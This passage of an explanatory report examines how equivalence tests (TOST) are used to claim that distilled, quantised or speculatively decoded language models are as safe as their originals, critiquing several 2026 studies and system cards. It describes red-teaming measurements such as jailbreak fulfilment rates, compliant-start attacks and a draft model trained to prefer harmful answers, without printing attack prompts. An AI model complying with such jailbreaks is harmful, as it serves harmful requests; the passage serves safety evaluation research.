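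Equivalence on one safety measure also doesn't guarantee equivalence on another. When replies were given a compliant start, Kaya's 4-bit Llama copy was equivalent to the original within a 5-point margin. But on 400 ordinary jailbreak prompts, the copy fulfilled 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. The Qwen copy's rate of harmful answers rose by 6.2 points after a compliant start but didn't change significantly on the ordinary jailbreaks. Testing only ordinary jailbreaks would therefore have missed the one change that made a model less safe.

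## How have published studies of language models used equivalence tests?

The published study closest to a safety test of a distilled model is Kadadekar's 2026 study of speculative decoding, a way to make a large model generate text faster. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large target model checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Kadadekar asked whether a draft model with poor safety training could lead the target model to accept harmful text.

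### A pass backed by nearly identical outputs

The study used three pairs of Llama and Qwen models and 953 prompts. Safety was the subject of 468 prompts, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about social bias and common falsehoods. The rest were academic questions. Each pair's target model answered the same prompts with and without a draft model, at temperature 0. With an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed TOST. The other two failed only because the target had perfect scores both with and without the draft model.

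These passes are credible mainly because speculative decoding at temperature 0 keeps a draft token only if it matches the target's most probable token, which is the one the target would have written anyway. The draft can therefore change the speed but not the text, apart from occasional rounding errors. Under the stricter of two acceptance rules, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs matched the target's own character for character. Only 10 of the others received a different safety label.

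Under the looser rule, 2 to 4 labels changed for each pair of models. Even if all four were among the 468 safety prompts and changed in the same direction, the exact upper limit for the difference would be about 2 points.

Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. But when the same target model checked their guesses, all 4,006 outputs were the same with either draft model.

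The counts alone would not justify every pass. The set of questions about common falsehoods has only 50 prompts, so the exact upper limit is 5.8 points even with no changed labels. Here, knowing how the method works makes up for the missing data. A distilled student writes every token itself, so its developer has no such reason to expect it to answer as the teacher does and has to rely on the data.

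### A pass that the data can't support

In one experiment, Kadadekar changed the number format instead of the draft model, running the same pairs in bf16 arithmetic, which rounds numbers differently from fp16. For one Qwen pair, only 36% of the outputs stayed identical. Its safety score on the jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, and the results table lists this 2.7-point difference as a pass with a 3-point margin.

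To pass, the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below 3 points, so

1.645 · SE < 3 − 2.7, which gives SE < 0.18 points.

The standard error is smallest if every changed label went in the same direction. The share of discordant prompts is then 2.7%, and the required number of prompts is

n = (0.027 − 0.027²) / 0.0018², or about 7,900 with the unrounded standard error.

The jailbreak set has 120 prompts. The study also reran prompts with different settings, but seven runs of each prompt would still give only 840 outputs, and reruns at temperature 0 add very little information.

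Three other comparisons in the same table have this problem. With differences of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.4 points, they would need at least 330, 1,240 and 1,760 independent prompts to pass, but their test sets have 120, 50 and 50. All nine verdicts in the table are consistent with checking only whether the observed difference was below 3 points, although the analysis may not have been done that way.

Kadadekar does not explain how the 2.7-point difference passed. Kadadekar argues that rounding errors are unrelated to whether a model refuses, and reports that none of 600 changed outputs, inspected by hand, switched between refusing and complying. This is some evidence that the number format has no systematic effect on safety, but it doesn't reduce the standard error. The 600 outputs also came from all the tasks, so the inspection could have missed changes concentrated in the jailbreak prompts, where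 at least 2.7% of the labels must have changed.

The study's software doesn't resolve the question either. It takes only the number of prompts and of safe responses for each version, which is too little to calculate a paired standard error. With the independent formula, even the Llama target would fail at a 3-point margin. Its two versions refused 100 harmful requests at the same rate, 79%, but the 90% interval extends 9.5 points on either side of zero. The paper also says the smallest difference the study could detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the pair. At the usual 80% power, this implies a standard error of at least 2.6 points, but a pair can pass at a 3-point margin only if the standard error is below 1.8.

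At best, the 90% interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from about 0.3 to 5.1 points, so the result is inconclusive at a 3-point margin. Because the safety score went up, the data might still support the weaker claim that the new format is less than 3 points worse, provided that fewer than about 14% of the labels changed. None of this affects the main finding about draft models, which rests on the nearly identical outputs.

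### Runs, puzzles and questions

Other studies from 2026 used TOST to test accuracy or quality instead of safety. They differ in what they count as one observation, which can affect the result as much as the choice of margin.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves. Across 12 models, this encouragement raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which they describe as consistent with equivalence within 5 points. The margin suits their argument because they wanted to rule out a rival explanation that they think predicts a gain of more than 10 points.

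Guo and colleagues ran each condition three times, and their equivalence test appears to treat each run as one observation. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.1%, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8 and 1.7 points. With so few runs, the critical value is 2.13 instead of 1.645, and the 90% interval for the gain is about −2.2 to 3.8 points. The result passes the equivalence test, but three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. They report standard deviations instead of bootstrap intervals because three values allow only ten different resamples.

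This approach would be dangerous for a small safety benchmark, because repeated runs don't measure how the models would do on other prompts. Suppose a teacher and its student are each run three times on the same 100 prompts. The teacher fulfils 4 harmful requests on average and the student 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. With runs as the observations, the 90% interval for the difference is about 1.1 to 2.9 points, and the student passes with a 3-point margin. With prompts as the observations, the formula for independent samples gives an interval of −3 to +7, so the student fails.

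In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solved logic puzzles equally accurately in English and Korean. They set the equivalence margin in advance at 10 points, based on the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands. The main test treated each of 2,400 puzzles per language as one observation, and all 12 models passed. The researchers sensibly left out three models with overall accuracy below 3%, since a model that fails nearly every puzzle in both languages would count as equivalent.

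A second test used 900 puzzles that had the same content in both languages. All 12 models passed again, although four of them had significant differences of 2.4 to 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues describe these models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" and warn that passing does not mean equal accuracy. For the model with the largest gap, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the published p-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points, so it would have failed with a 5-point margin. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would allow a student to pass with a jailbreak rate of nearly 14% when its teacher's rate is 4%.

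*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers. Eight models had similar average deviations from the expert answers, between 77.6% and 80.5%. The paper treated each question as one observation and reported that all 28 pairs of these eight models were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 pairs within 3.

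The published intervals don't fit these verdicts. Aledhari and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' scores as independent. Under that test, the 90% interval for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT extends to about 6.6 points, so this pair should fail with a 5-point margin. No pair could pass with a 3-point margin, even if its averages were equal. A paired test would probably support the 5-point result, because the models' scores on individual questions are correlated at 0.85 or higher.

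| Study | Comparison | Margin | One observation | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Target model with and without a draft model | 3 points | Prompt | 25 of 27 comparisons equivalent |
| Guo and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and prompts encouraging longer reasoning | 5 points | Run, three per condition | Consistent with equivalence for 12 models |
| Choi and colleagues | English and Korean puzzles | 10 points | Puzzle | All 12 models equivalent |
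| Aledhari and colleagues | Pairs of eight models | 5 points | Question | All 28 pairs equivalent |

### Claims made without an equivalence test

These studies at least named an equivalence margin and ran a test. Using rules registered before the analysis, Singh examined how developers support the claim that a compressed model matches its original. The audit began with 17 claims from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. Singh dropped one because its recorded quotation was not in the source.

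None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original's accuracy that the compressed model kept. None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks the claim covered, although three released them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot run a paired test on any of the 16 claims.

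Singh does not call any of the claims false. Five of the 16 sources could not be checked because they reported too little or used a measure that the method did not cover. Of the other 11, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, and one had too few under the median estimate of how often the models disagree. The corrected formula requires 39% more questions, so any of the ten with less than that to spare would also have too few. Having enough questions would make a test informative, but a model could still fail it.

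At one stage of the audit, Singh also mistook results for margins, using the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin. For ten days, the published count of claims with too few questions was four. Singh withdrew that analysis because a measured difference is not a standard the source had set for itself.

Singh also applied both kinds of test to the 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models. In most of them, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

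| Comparisons | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,398 with older models, compressed by volunteers | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| 309 with newer models, compressed by one company | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

(A few comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different.)

The newer models differed less from their originals, but a smaller share of the comparisons was conclusive. The 16 audited claims are too few to estimate how common these failings are across the field. Two sessions of a language model extracted the details of each claim, and Singh resolved their disagreements, so no second person checked the work independently.

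### Reporting a distilled model's safety

Singh proposes a reporting standard with five requirements, and argues that it applies to any two models similar enough to be worth comparing. A developer could adapt it to a distilled model as follows:

1. Declare a margin. A safety claim needs one for the jailbreak rate and another for over-refusal, with stricter margins for the most severe harms. The developer should also name the version of the teacher.
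2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin. For a claim that the student is no less safe, the one-sided non-inferiority test is enough. The standard error should allow for prompts that share a goal or an attack template.
3. Report the changes in individual answers as well as the overall difference. The developer should say how many requests only the student fulfilled and how many only the teacher did, and how often two runs of the teacher disagree.
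4. Compare the number of prompts with the number the test needed. This includes stating the assumed true difference.
5. Release the results for each prompt. For compressed models, Singh puts the size of such a file at a few megabytes.

The last requirement is harder to meet for safety tests, because the responses may contain dangerous instructions. Kadadekar withheld the harmful responses for this reason and published only overall rates. A developer could instead publish an identifier for each prompt and both models' labels, which is enough for a paired test. Adding the goal and template identifiers would let researchers account for clusters. Outside researchers would still need controlled access to the responses to check the judge.

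Singh's standard assumes the scoring is accurate, so a safety report should also give the judge's error rates on each model. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from a response raised a model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%. The report should also identify the exact student model that the developer tested. When Singh compared two compression methods using five samples of calibration text, which method did better depended on the sample in 5 of 8 cases. Results could similarly depend on the seed used for distillation.

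For the running example with 2-point margins, a developer could write:

> "Before testing, we set margins of 2 percentage points for the jailbreak rate and the over-refusal rate. We gave the student and the released teacher the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once each. The jailbreak rate was 4.5% for the student and 3.5% for the teacher, a difference of 1.0 point (90% interval: −0.04 to 2.04). Because the interval extends past our margin, we cannot conclude that the student is as safe as its teacher. The student's over-refusal rate was 0.6 points higher, and the 90% interval (−0.3 to 1.5) is within our margin. The student alone fulfilled 25 harmful requests, and the teacher alone fulfilled 15. Two runs of the teacher disagreed on 24 requests. Our jailbreak test had enough prompts for 80% power if the models were equally safe (about 620 needed), but not if the student was 1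 point worse (about 2,470 needed). We have published the labels for every prompt and the judge's error rates on each model."

If the developer had declared a 3-point margin for jailbreaks, it could state that the student is at most 3 points less safe than its teacher. The statement should still include the interval and both models' rates. The intervals assume independent prompts.

### "On par" in a system card

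OpenAI's system cards, which compare successive models, do not meet this standard. One describes GPT-5.5 as "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking and notes that the regressions in most categories were not statistically significant, but a non-significant difference does not meet the second requirement, which is for an equivalence test.

A model can't pass an equivalence test if the observed difference is larger than the margin, however many prompts the developer runs. GPT-5.5's score for extremism fell by 7.5 points, so OpenAI would have needed a margin wider than that to show equivalence. In its comparison of GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2, the score for violence fell by 7.8 points, which would also have required a wider margin than the drop.

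The prompts in these tests are deliberately difficult, so a fall of 7 or 8 points could mean a much smaller fall in ordinary use. That might justify a wide equivalence margin, but OpenAI would have to argue for it before seeing the scores. It could then call the models on par in the categories where the interval fits inside the margin, and report extremism and violence separately.
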